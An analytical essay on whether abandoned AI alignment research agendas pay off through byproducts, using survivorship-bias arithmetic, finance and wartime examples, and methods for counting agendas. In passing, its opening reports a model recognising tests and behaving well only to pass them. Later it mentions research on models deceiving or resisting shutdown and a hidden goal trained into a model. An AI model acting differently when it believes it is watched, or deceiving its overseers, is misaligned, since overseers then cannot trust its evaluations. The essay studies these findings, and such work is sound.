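# Do Failed AI Alignment Agendas Pay Off Through Byproducts? Survivorship Bias and the Base Rate of Spillover

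## The claim that failed alignment agendas pay off anyway

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They have proposed many research programmes, and have since abandoned some or let them shrink. A few of the abandoned programmes produced a technique, theorem or tool that other people still use.

Shard theory, a 2022 account of how human values form, led one of its two founders, Alex Turner, to propose experiments on a small maze-solving neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's internal activity often made it appear to ignore the cheese. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector of the same general kind while testing the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time on tests where it had shown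 no misbehaviour before the subtraction.

Such a vector is easy to make. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the cheese vector is the difference between the activations with cheese in the maze and without it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) applied the idea to language models. Its method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result at that layer while the model answers. Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Subtracting a vector for that recognition partly undid the effect, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a Google DeepMind team. Researchers still build on steering. *VERS* (2026), a paper on controlling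 reasoning models, discusses the 2023 method among its predecessors. It is less clear how much credit shard theory deserves, since the 2023 paper cites related work from 2022.

People can draw three conclusions of different strength from a case like this. The weak claim is that at least one failed alignment agenda has left something useful. The middle claim is that this happens often enough to matter when someone chooses which research to do or fund. The strong claim is that more than half of failed agendas leave something useful. One good example is enough to establish the weak claim, but it gives very little support to the other two, because they are about a rate and nobody can estimate a rate from a single success.

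### The terms

*Research Agendas*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, describes a research agenda as laying out the areas that a person or group is working on or would like others to work on. An alignment agenda is narrower, with a stated aim and an account of how reaching it would make AI systems do what people intend.

An agenda has faded when neither its founders nor any successors still pursue the original aim, under any name. The Google DeepMind team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and wrote that it was disappointed by progress towards that goal, but one team's departure does not mean the agenda has faded. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the goal is still alive and cites recent results as evidence. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each containing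 64 channels. Using a newer method, researchers have explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although they did so in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

A byproduct is a tool, result, dataset or concept that came out of an agenda, was not its final aim, and now serves other purposes. Even a clever paper doesn't count if nobody has used it since. The steering vector is an example of a byproduct, since it came out of shard theory, which aimed to explain how values form.

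Survivorship bias is the error of estimating a rate from cases that are visible because they succeeded. Someone who judges a new restaurant's chances of survival by walking down a busy street will count only the restaurants that are still open. Memory can bias estimates about alignment agendas in the same way. A reader who knows about the Claude test can trace it back to the maze and then to shard theory, but an agenda that left nothing has no later work to trace back from. Written records don't fully correct for this. The LessWrong index lists well over a hundred posts, dozens of which announce or update an agenda, but only two have titles about why the author is not working on one.

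The dispute is therefore about the base rate of spillover, which is the share of all faded agendas, including forgotten ones, that left a useful byproduct.

### What the agendas hoped to achieve

Eight agendas come up repeatedly in this argument. They are at very different stages, and some of them are still active.

- Agent foundations, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sought a mathematical theory of what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals. With such a theory, builders could work out how a very capable system would behave before switching it on.
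- Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, would train an AI to imitate a person who has several copies of an earlier AI as assistants, and then repeat the process. The hope was that ability would grow with every round while human judgement stayed in charge.
- Debate sets two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. If lies are harder to defend than truths, the judge could supervise systems that know far more than any person does.
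- Impact measures penalise an AI for large side effects. A system with a badly stated goal would then do only limited damage.
- Quantilizers pick at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a person might plausibly take, where an ordinary optimiser would take the single highest-scoring action. The purpose was to avoid extreme actions that score well only because the scoring is wrong.
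- Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, seeks a way to make a model report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. The standard example is a model that knows a thief has taken a diamond while the security camera still shows it in place.
- Shard theory describes values as influences on decisions that particular situations activate and that past rewards have built up. In the example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile sets off a person's reward centre and strengthens the thoughts that led to it; applied to AI, the hope was that developers could shape a system's values by choosing what to reward and when.
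- Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to understand fully how neural networks work, down to the individual computations. An inspector could then check directly whether a model is, for instance, scheming.

### Why the rate matters

A funder comparing two agendas can write a rough sum for each:

expected value = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of a byproduct × value of a byproduct)

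Suppose an ambitious agenda has a 1% chance of success, that success would be worth 100 units, and that a typical byproduct is worth 4. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. With a byproduct rate of 50%, the sum is

0.01 × 100 + 0.50 × 4 = 1 + 2 = 3 units.

With a byproduct rate of 5%, it is

0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 4 = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 units.

(Strictly, the byproduct should count only when the agenda fails, which means multiplying that part by 0.99. It makes almost no difference here.)

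Now suppose the same money could fund a modest project with a 20% chance of a result worth 10 units and no byproducts. That project has an expected value of 2 units. The ambitious agenda has an expected value of 1 + 4*q* units, where *q* is the byproduct rate, so it is the better choice only if *q* is above 25%. It would be the better choice at a rate of 50% but not at 5%.

The rate at which failed agendas leave byproducts does not always determine which project is worth more. If the ambitious agenda had a 3% chance of success, it would be worth 3 units before counting any byproducts, and it would beat the modest project whatever the rate. If a typical byproduct were worth less than 1 unit, the modest project would win even if every failed agenda left one. Between these cases, the choice depends on the rate, and the middle form of the claim has practical consequences.

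The 25% threshold also favors the ambitious agenda, because it assumes that the modest project produces no useful byproducts. But ordinary research produces tools too. If the modest project left a 4-unit byproduct one time in five, it would be worth 2.8 units, and the ambitious agenda would need a rate of 45% to match it. Byproducts are therefore a reason to choose ambitious agendas only if those agendas leave more of them, or better ones, than the alternatives do.

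The estimate also needs correcting for counterfactual credit, the part of a byproduct's value that would have been absent or delayed without the agenda. If other researchers would have supplied half of the value anyway, a 4-unit byproduct counts for 2, and the original threshold rises from 25% to 50%. A funder who believes the middle form of the claim because of a few famous tools could easily be wrong about both the rate of spillover and the credit, and the two errors multiply.

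### Who argues from byproducts

Adam Shimi makes the clearest argument of this kind in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). Shimi would not bet on any alignment proposal then available, yet wanted more work on many of them, because science advances through ideas that later researchers correct, adapt and often discard "except for a small bit". The essay discusses seven lines of work, including ELK, and gives a doubt and a benefit for each. Shimi disagreed with ELK's constraints, its statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but credited it with pushing people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

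This is the middle form, or close to it, since Shimi uses the expected byproducts as a reason to do the research. It is not the strong form, because Shimi expected researchers to redirect or abandon many of these approaches and predicted that most attempts to find new angles "will be garbage".

The essay's historical evidence is too weak to support its conclusion. Copernicus's astronomy, the failed attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism before Einstein, and Yutaka Taniyama's mistakes "in the right direction" were all followed by something great. Shimi also borrows an exercise from the investor Paul Graham, who looks at the most successful companies and asks why their first products were better than they seemed. That exercise can't show how often a lame-looking product leads nowhere. The seven alignment examples are better evidence in one respect, because Shimi named them in April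 2022, before anyone could know how they would turn out. But the benefits listed are mostly clearer concepts and better discussion, which are harder to value than a tool and probably worth less on average.

The Google DeepMind team makes a more limited case. Neel Nanda, who leads it, had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models by July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to his interview with Rob Wiblin. In its post, the team nevertheless lists "genuine partial progress" from years of interpretability research, including the discovery that models plan ahead and better explanations of why real models deceive or resist shutdown. It also says the field's skills and tools transfer well to other safety problems. All of this supports the weak form, though the larger agenda has not faded. It would be a strange argument for funding long shots, because in the same post the team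 is sceptical of "ungrounded long-term bets" and recommends measuring progress on concrete tasks.

Its account of sparse autoencoders shows why a byproduct alone does little to show that an agenda paid off. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into separate, readable concepts, and the team spent much of 2024 on them. They proved useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. But they did not beat a plain steering vector in the Claude test, where the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team cut back its work on them because the benefit did not seem to justify the field's level of investment, which the expected-value sum above leaves out.

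Other defenders of ambitious research don't rely on byproducts. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that full understanding might be impossible and defends the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff. In the terms of the sum, it appeals to the value of success. Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. His objection concerns the unforeseen uses of research that succeeds, though readers could easily mistake it for an argument from byproducts.

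### Who doubts that past agendas yielded much

Charbel-Raphaël's post went through 20 ways interpretability might help with safety and rejected most of them. The main objection was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. By that argument, even a tool that people use may deserve little counterfactual credit, because a simpler method would have worked as well. But the post dates from August 2023, and the Claude test is a fairly direct counterexample, because the DeepMind team thinks it is very difficult to build test data realistic enough to solve the problem by ordinary means.

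A byproduct can also do harm. In the discussion under *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter finds the theory a fairly good description of how current language models make decisions, but thinks the conclusions people drew from it about alignment are largely wrong. The commenter judges that its uses so far "have probably caused more mistakes than progress". On that view, an honest count of shard theory's byproducts would include the misleading ideas as well as the good tool.

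*The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem, makes the more sweeping claim that most alignment researchers work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. It explains this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces "toy but tangible outputs", so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The post assumes its main premise and doesn't count real researchers, so it cannot establish that spillover is rare. It also doesn't argue against ambitious work, since its author wants more people on the hardest problems. But if real careers often go the way Alice's does, the hardest agendas tend to end early and leave nothing to cite, so anyone who later collects examples of useful failures will miss them.

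## How remembering the successes inflates the apparent rate

How far those missing failures distort the rate depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the true share of faded agendas that left a byproduct. Let *a* be the chance that people remember an agenda that left one, and *b* the chance that they remember an agenda that left nothing. Someone who can draw only on remembered agendas will see

apparent rate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

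Suppose 100 agendas have faded and 10 of them left a byproduct, so *p* is 10%. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, people remember 9 of the 10 agendas that left something and 9 of the 90 that left nothing. Half of the remembered agendas left a byproduct, so the rate looks like 50%, five times the true rate. This can happen even if every story people tell about the 18 remembered agendas is accurate.

The calculation is easier to run backwards with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 50% is odds of 1, and a rate of 10% is odds of 1/9. In that form

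true odds = apparent odds × *b*/*a*.

In the example the apparent odds are 1 and *b*/*a* is 1/9, which gives back the true rate of 10%. Other values of *b*/*a* give very different answers from the same remembered cases:

| *b*/*a* | True rate if the apparent rate is 50% | True rate if the apparent rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 50% |
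| 1/9 | 10% | 31% |
| 1/20 | 5% | 17% |

If people remember a fruitful agenda three times as readily as a barren one (*b*/*a* = 1/3), an apparent rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 25%, the threshold in the invented funding choice above. A funder can therefore doubt the middle claim without believing in drastic forgetting.

The size of the bias depends only on the ratio between the two recall rates. If people remembered 9% of the fruitful agendas and 1% of the barren ones, they would still, on average, remember equal numbers of each. But they would remember only about two of the hundred agendas, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

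### What a success story can prove

The steering vector example establishes the weak claim and shows a route from a theory to an experiment to a tool that other researchers could adapt. A funder could therefore reasonably ask whether a new proposal will produce experiments that outsiders can reuse.

A single example of a byproduct is weak evidence of how often faded agendas leave one. Suppose a field has 100 faded agendas, each with an independent 2% chance of leaving a byproduct. The chance of at least one success is 87%. If each agenda instead has a 50% chance, at least one success is practically certain. Finding an example is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 2% rate.

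Social scientists call this mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Farrell (2003), in *Selection bias*, criticized *Built to Last* for it. *Built to Last* is a business book that drew lessons from 18 companies with long records of success. Farrell had not read it and relied on a description in *The Economist*. An author who studies only the risk-takers that did well can't know whether far more risk-takers went under.

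A commenter under Farrell's post objected that medical researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer without worrying much about the many smokers who never got it. The objection is partly fair, because researchers can choose patients because they are ill, compare their smoking rate with that of healthy people, and learn that smoking raises the risk. But they can't learn from that comparison alone what share of smokers will fall ill. The middle and strong claims about byproducts depend on that kind of number, and collections of success stories usually lack even a comparison group.

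### Funds that vanish from the data

Finance researchers have measured this bias in mutual funds, which tend to disappear after poor results, often by merging into another fund. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) started with the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When one merged, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received.

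Their main sample held 188 American common-stock funds with at least $15 million each, of which 42 had merged by the end of 1993. After adjustment for risk, the surviving funds trailed their benchmark by about 0.13% a year, and the vanished funds trailed by 2.88%. They estimated that leaving out the vanished funds inflated average performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Since the typical fund trails its benchmark by about 0.7%, a bias of that size could make it look as if funds beat their benchmarks on average.

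The same researchers, Elton, Gruber and Blake, later checked a database whose title described it as "Survivor Bias Free" (*A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, 2001). It listed the dead funds but often lacked their monthly returns. Of 154 funds with less than $15 million, 71 survived to the end of 1993 and 83 merged or closed (the fate of five is uncertain). The database had complete monthly returns for 69 of the 71 survivors but only 24 of the 83 others.

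If survival takes the place of a byproduct in the formula, those counts give *a* = 97% and *b* = 29%, so *b*/*a* is about 0.3. An analyst who used only the funds with complete data would conclude that 74% of small funds had survived, when the true figure was 46%. Similarly, an index could name every alignment agenda and still mislead a reader who looked up only those with a good write-up, if the failures were less likely to have one.

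Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that survivorship bias grew from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% in samples longer than 15 years, because more funds had time to disappear. If people keep forgetting agendas that produced no useful byproducts, the oldest agendas will look the most productive. The size of the effect in finance does not carry over to alignment research, because funds disappear from records for different reasons than people forget agendas.

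### What Wald wrote about aircraft

Popular explanations of survivorship bias usually use a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the story, American commanders want to armour bombers where the returning planes have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines, where the returning planes have few holes, because planes hit there never came back.

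Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found "a solid germ of truth" in this story but very little evidence for the best parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the fact that the worst-damaged planes were missing. The confrontation with the commanders is a reconstruction, and so is the famous picture of a plane covered in red dots, which is based on artwork that Moll, in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes*, dates to about 2005.

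*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of Wald's wartime memoranda, gives a hypothetical example in which 400 planes set out and 359 return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have only 19% of the hits, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and has 39% of the hits. Wald assumed that shots land in proportion to area and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, and calculated that a single hit on the engines would bring the plane down 39% of the time, and a single hit on the fuselage 5%.

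His equation has the same form as the one for remembered agendas. The share of survived hits that landed on a given part equals the share of all hits that land there, times the chance of surviving such a hit, divided by the sum of the same product over every part. Wald also showed that the distribution of all hits and the chances of surviving them cannot both be determined from the returning planes alone. If all the holes are in one of two areas, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. To tell which, Wald needed information from outside the sample, such as the known spread of the enemy's guns or a trial with dummy bullets.

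If nearly all the agendas someone remembers left something useful, then perhaps nearly all agendas do, or perhaps people forget the ones that don't. Collecting more remembered agendas will not show which explanation is right.

(The memoranda came through a filter of their own. According to Casselman, Wallis found a box of the group's papers around 1980 and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy read everything, judged most of it not worth preserving, and saved only the package by Wald.)

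### Why risky work looks better than it is

*a* and *b* probably differ between kinds of agenda, although so far they have been treated as the same. The difference is a problem for anyone who uses byproducts to argue for ambitious research in particular.

Jerker Denrell's 2003 paper, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that managers learn mostly from surviving firms. A risky practice can then appear to improve performance even if it has no relation to performance among all the firms that tried it. A later review, *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, restates the core of the model, in which each firm's performance follows a normal distribution and only firms above some threshold survive. The survivors' average performance then rises with the variance, because the best results remain in the sample and the worst drop out.

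This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that cautious firms and risky firms both earn 0% on average, that the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the cautious firms and 30 for the risky ones, and that any firm losing more than 10% closes. The cautious survivors will average a return of about 3%, and the risky survivors about 18%. Risk adds nothing to the average return across all firms, but an observer who saw only the survivors would conclude that it pays very well. The observer would also miss the closures, which affect 37% of the risky firms and 16% of the cautious ones.

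Ambitious alignment agendas resemble the risky firms in Denrell's model, since most of them were attempts at a very large payoff. If people remember an agenda for the best thing it left, the remembered ambitious agendas will look more fruitful than the remembered modest ones, even if the two kinds yield the same on average. That would be a worse error than an inflated rate, because a funder needs to compare the two kinds. If people forgot barren agendas of both kinds equally often, and remembered fruitful ones equally often, the same factor would multiply both sets of odds and their ratio would not change. In Denrell's model, the comparison is distorted too.

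The parallel has limits. A firm that loses enough money closes, but people may still remember a fruitless agenda because its founder is famous or its central idea is fun to argue about.

Better records would not fully solve the problem either. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea for this research at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that these traits were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly". Denrell adds that people describe the same decision as visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it doesn't. An alignment researcher who spends five years on an unpopular idea could be described either way, and which one people choose will depend heavily on whether somebody later finds a use for the work.

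### Errors that run the other way

A byproduct can become such common knowledge that people stop citing its source and forget where it came from. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Engineers who use calculus, for example, don't cite Newton or Leibniz.

The formula assumes that anyone who remembers an agenda also knows whether it left a byproduct. Of the 18 remembered agendas, 9 did. If 3 of those 9 now appear to have left nothing because nobody credits them, the apparent rate falls from 50% to 33%, still far above the true 10%. The two errors would cancel only if four fifths of the remembered successes lost their credit.

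Uncredited absorption matters a good deal, though, when people forget fewer of the barren agendas. If they remembered 60% of those agendas instead of 10%, the apparent rate would be about 14%, and losing credit for the same 3 successes would bring it just under the true rate. In alignment, uncredited absorption probably hides concepts more than tools, because software usually comes with a paper or repository that names its makers, while a useful distinction can pass into everyday speech within a few years.

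Other byproducts are real but appear late. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets little notice for a long time and then suddenly gets a lot. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score for this and applied it to 22 million papers. The method draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year. For each year in between, it measures how far the actual count falls below the line and divides that by the year's count, or by 1 if nobody cited the paper. The score is the sum of these results. A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 20 in the next year scores 190, while one that reaches the same peak by gaining one citation a year scores 0.

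Many of the high-scoring papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, took over a century. The most extreme cases often became important in another discipline, which makes them good examples of spillover. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites an earlier finding that more than half of the late-recognized papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

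When Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is "not exceptional", they mean that the scores form a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. The vast majority of papers score low. The 22 million also include only papers with at least one citation, so work that nobody ever cited is missing from the total. Earlier research, which *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises, found that a paper's chance of revival falls rapidly the longer it goes with almost no citations.

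Any count of alignment agendas is therefore provisional. Shard theory dates from 2022, so a count in 2026 covers its first four years. Late recognition would raise *p* itself, the share of agendas that have left something useful, and better records today could not reveal that rise. The citation evidence makes a moderate rise plausible, but it gives little reason to expect a rate of 10% to become 50%.

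Some failures are memorable because they failed. Far more people have heard of the 1989 announcement of cold fusion than of most sound chemistry from that year. If alignment researchers treat certain failed agendas as cautionary tales, *b* rises and could exceed *a*. With a true rate of 10%, an *a* of 50% and a *b* of 90%, people would remember 5 fruitful agendas and 81 barren ones, and the apparent rate would be about 6%. But a large public failure is more likely to be remembered this way than an idea that two people dropped after months of work, because fewer people would have heard of the idea in the first place.

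A correction for survivorship bias can also go too far. *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013) describes an argument from mutual fund research that studies understate performance when they include closed funds. Investors leave a fund after bad returns, and some of those returns were bad luck, so a closed fund's record looks worse than the fund really was. Similarly, an agenda that produces a popular tool early on may keep its funding more easily and so be less likely to fade. The spillover rate among faded agendas could then understate the rate among all ambitious agendas, even with perfect records.

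### What would show that *a* exceeds *b*

If people know what byproducts, if any, each remembered agenda left, the apparent rate is too high when *a* is greater than *b* and too low when *a* is less than *b*. Calling the famous examples "survivorship bias" does not show which is greater. There is a decent reason to expect *a* to be greater, since each new use of a tool gives somebody an occasion to mention its origin. But this is an argument about how memory should work, and someone could test it.

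The test needs a list of agendas drawn up before their results were known, such as an old set of grants or an index page as it stood in a particular year. Researchers would first search papers and code, rather than ask around, to find which agendas have faded and which of those left a byproduct. They would then ask people in the field to name every faded agenda they can remember. The share of faded agendas with a byproduct that people named would be an estimate of *a*, and the share of those without one would be an estimate of *b*. The old list would serve the same purpose as Wald's dummy bullets. It would miss agendas that never appeared on any list, which need a separate estimate.

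A short list would not be enough. Suppose it held 40 faded agendas, 4 of them fruitful, and people named all 4 of those and 18 of the other 36. That would suggest an *a* of 100% and a *b* of 50%. But if people had named 22 of the 40 at random, they would have included all 4 fruitful ones about 8% of the time. With 100 agendas in the same proportions, the chance of naming every fruitful one at random would be only about 0.2%.

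## How to count agendas that left nothing

Deciding which agendas belong on such a list can change the spillover rate a lot, even before anyone searches for byproducts. As an invented example, suppose 16 agendas have faded and 3 of them left a tool or result that other researchers use. The rate is then 3/16, or 19%. All the variations on this count are invented too.

### What counts as one agenda

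*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual series listing research in the field, calls an agenda "an odd unit". An agenda can be larger than one team, and one researcher can work on several. *Methodology*, which covers the 2025 list, says that similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can hold an agenda together. The 2025 list has about 70 agendas, after some were split and others merged, and *Methodology* warns that the scheme will need changing in later years.

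A careful counter could enter the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as one agenda, two, or four. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes three themes in its new research: new foundations for optimisation to replace the usual way of training neural networks, parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and experiments on particular alignment problems. Together with the older agent foundations research, these make four agendas, or two if the new themes are grouped. But MIRI also described the new work as a fresh attack on the problem that agent foundations had always addressed, which is a reason to count it all as one agenda.

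In the invented count, if we split an agenda that left nothing into five, the total rises to 20 and the rate falls to 15%. If we instead split an agenda that produced a tool into five, and credit the tool to every piece, the rate rises to 35% (7 of 20).

Defining agendas very broadly would also leave few failures to study. Gavin, who compiled the 2023 list, wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in five years, unless one used a category as vague as "ontology identification" (working out how an AI system represents the world).

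The least arbitrary way to count agendas is to treat each stated aim as one agenda. Researchers should settle these units before they look for byproducts, and should credit each byproduct to one agenda or split the credit into shares that add up to one.

### What counts as failure

An agenda can drop out of sight in several ways, and most of them are not failure.

- Abandoned: the founders have stopped and nobody else pursues the aim. The nearest public example is the research that MIRI began in 2017. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.
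- Renamed: the work goes on under another title. The 2023 list had an entry for "prosaic alignment", which means nudging a model towards good behaviour by training on its outputs. The 2024 compilers changed the name to "iterative alignment", because they thought the people doing the work would not endorse the old one.
- Absorbed: other people take over the aim. A commenter under the 2024 list pointed out that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which set out to build an automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers replied that related work continued elsewhere in OpenAI and in the wider field, and the commenter agreed that the agenda was still alive.
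- Paused: somebody still means to return to it, or keeps it going at a low level. Some MIRI staff tried to rescue the 2017 research after Soares's announcement, and MIRI gave it smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022.
- Publicly silent: the work may be continuing, but nothing has come out. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center, the group behind ELK, had nothing public to show in Gavin's 2023 list and several papers in the next one.

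An agenda with no recent output may also have continued under another name. The 2024 compilers found no public output that year from Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", a plan to make models reason in readable language and then check the reasoning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 17 outputs on much the same idea under "chain of thought monitoring".

An agenda counts as faded only if it was abandoned, or if it was absorbed by new owners who kept a tool and dropped the aim. Shard theory is hard to classify. The 2024 compilers listed its "descendents" as live and called them "more of an empirical ML agenda", but the entry still included the original hope of finding training methods that favour human-friendly values.

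Suppose 40 agendas from an old list no longer appear under their old names. Sixteen were abandoned, and 3 of those left something useful. Another 12 were renamed or absorbed, and 8 of those left something useful, since people tend to take over work they find useful. The last 12 are paused or silent and have left nothing so far. The correct rate counts only the abandoned agendas and is 3/16, or 19%. Adding the renamed and absorbed agendas would raise it to 11/28, or 39%, while adding only the paused and silent ones would lower it to 3/28, or 11%.

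### What counts as useful

Grading byproducts on a four-step scale distinguishes a phrase that people still quote from a tool that a company relies on. Some of the examples come from agendas that other researchers still pursue, so they illustrate the grades but can't be used to estimate how often failed agendas produce byproducts.

| Grade | What a search finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that outsiders use or cite | A small project on the "sharp left turn", if nobody took up its findings |
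| 1 | A concept or warning that people still cite | Corrigibility |
| 2 | A result or tool that other researchers use | Timeless decision theory |
| 3 | A tool for building or testing deployed AI systems | The steering vector in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test |

The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. Gavin's list shows a postmortem as the project's only output in 2023, and $269,200 in funding for one researcher. The project would move up to grade 1 if other people still cited the postmortem as a warning.

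Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction or shutdown, and MIRI counts early statements of the problem among its contributions. Timeless decision theory, another MIRI idea, concerns how to choose when others can predict the choice, and it only just reaches grade 2. A researcher commenting under Gavin's list cited a paper that puts it, a successor and two older theories into one formal framework, which is closer to studying a result than to using it.

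The choice of cut-off matters more than most other decisions. If 9 of the 16 faded agendas have grade 0, 4 have grade 1, 2 have grade 2 and 1 has grade 3, the rate is 44% for grade 1 or higher, 19% for grade 2 or higher, and 6% for grade 3. Defenders and doubters of the middle claim could each accurately quote a rate from this count. Grade 2 seems the most sensible main cut-off, because citing an idea takes almost no effort, but a report should give the rate at every cut-off.

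MIRI would probably object that the scale misses the purpose of its research. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and weren't supposed to. He said its value was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. This is a fair objection to using the scale to measure an agenda's total worth. But clearer thinking is spillover only if it spreads beyond the people who did the research, and when it does, others will usually cite the idea or build on it, which gives the agenda at least grade 1.

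### Credit and time

For each byproduct at grade 2 or 3, whoever is counting should look for an earlier version and for people who were working towards it independently. A crude rule gives full credit if the search finds neither, half if others were close, and none if the byproduct already existed. If each group contains one of the three byproducts in the invented count, the total is 1.5 credits and the rate falls from 19% to 9%.

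The rule is too harsh on people who make an old idea usable. MIRI notes that Archimedes could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone made it easy to teach. If we gave no credit for anything with a predecessor, Newton and Leibniz would get none. A count should therefore report the credited rate beside the raw one, with a sentence on what the agenda added to each byproduct.

Researchers also need time to find uses for what an agenda leaves. MIRI thought it very hard to know what ideas might follow "five or ten years after a given insight". If 6 of the 16 agendas faded in the past two years and have left nothing so far, while the 10 older ones left all 3 byproducts, the rate is 0% for the recent group and 30% for the older one. The combined rate of 19% describes neither group well. Recent failures still provide some evidence, because a tool can appear while its agenda is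 active, as the steering vector did.

Reporting results by years since an agenda faded requires a date for when it faded, which can be hard to settle. For MIRI's 2017 research, it could be December 2020, when Soares wrote that the research had largely failed, or 2023, when MIRI shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication. By December 2026, either six years or about three had passed since the agenda faded. The later date fits the definition better, since people were still working towards the aim after 2020, but anyone counting should record both.

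### Research that nobody published

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so new results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. MIRI worried that alignment insights might also help others build more capable AI, and its researchers reported thinking more freely in meetings that would stay private. Two years later MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

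Public lists can't fill this gap. Gavin left out "the secret work", and the next two lists are based only on public information. *Methodology* also acknowledges that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", or work that someone could already write up as a paper. An agenda kept in private documents may therefore be missing altogether, while one like MIRI's is on record without its results.

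Private results should be graded "unknown" rather than 0, because they can be useful even if outsiders can't see them. Staff who leave can take ideas with them, and a company can use an unpublished tool on its own deployed models, which would be a grade 3 byproduct with no public trace. If the invented count included 4 more faded agendas with unknown results, the rate would lie between 3/20 and 7/20, or 15% and 35%. For MIRI the lower end is more likely, because Soares thought in 2018 that its current insights weren't of much practical use. The range should stay wide for an AI company, which has products to try its private tools on.

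### Agendas missing from every list

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has marks. The same method, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, works with two lists of agendas:

estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists.

Suppose list A has 30 faded agendas, list B has 20, and 12 are on both. List A contains 12 of the 20 agendas on list B, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all faded agendas, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. The two lists together name 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 agendas, so about 12 are on neither.

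These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 from the result. Here it gives 31 × 21/13 − 1, or about 49. With the usual 95% margin of error, the total could be anywhere from 38, the number of agendas already named, to about 61.

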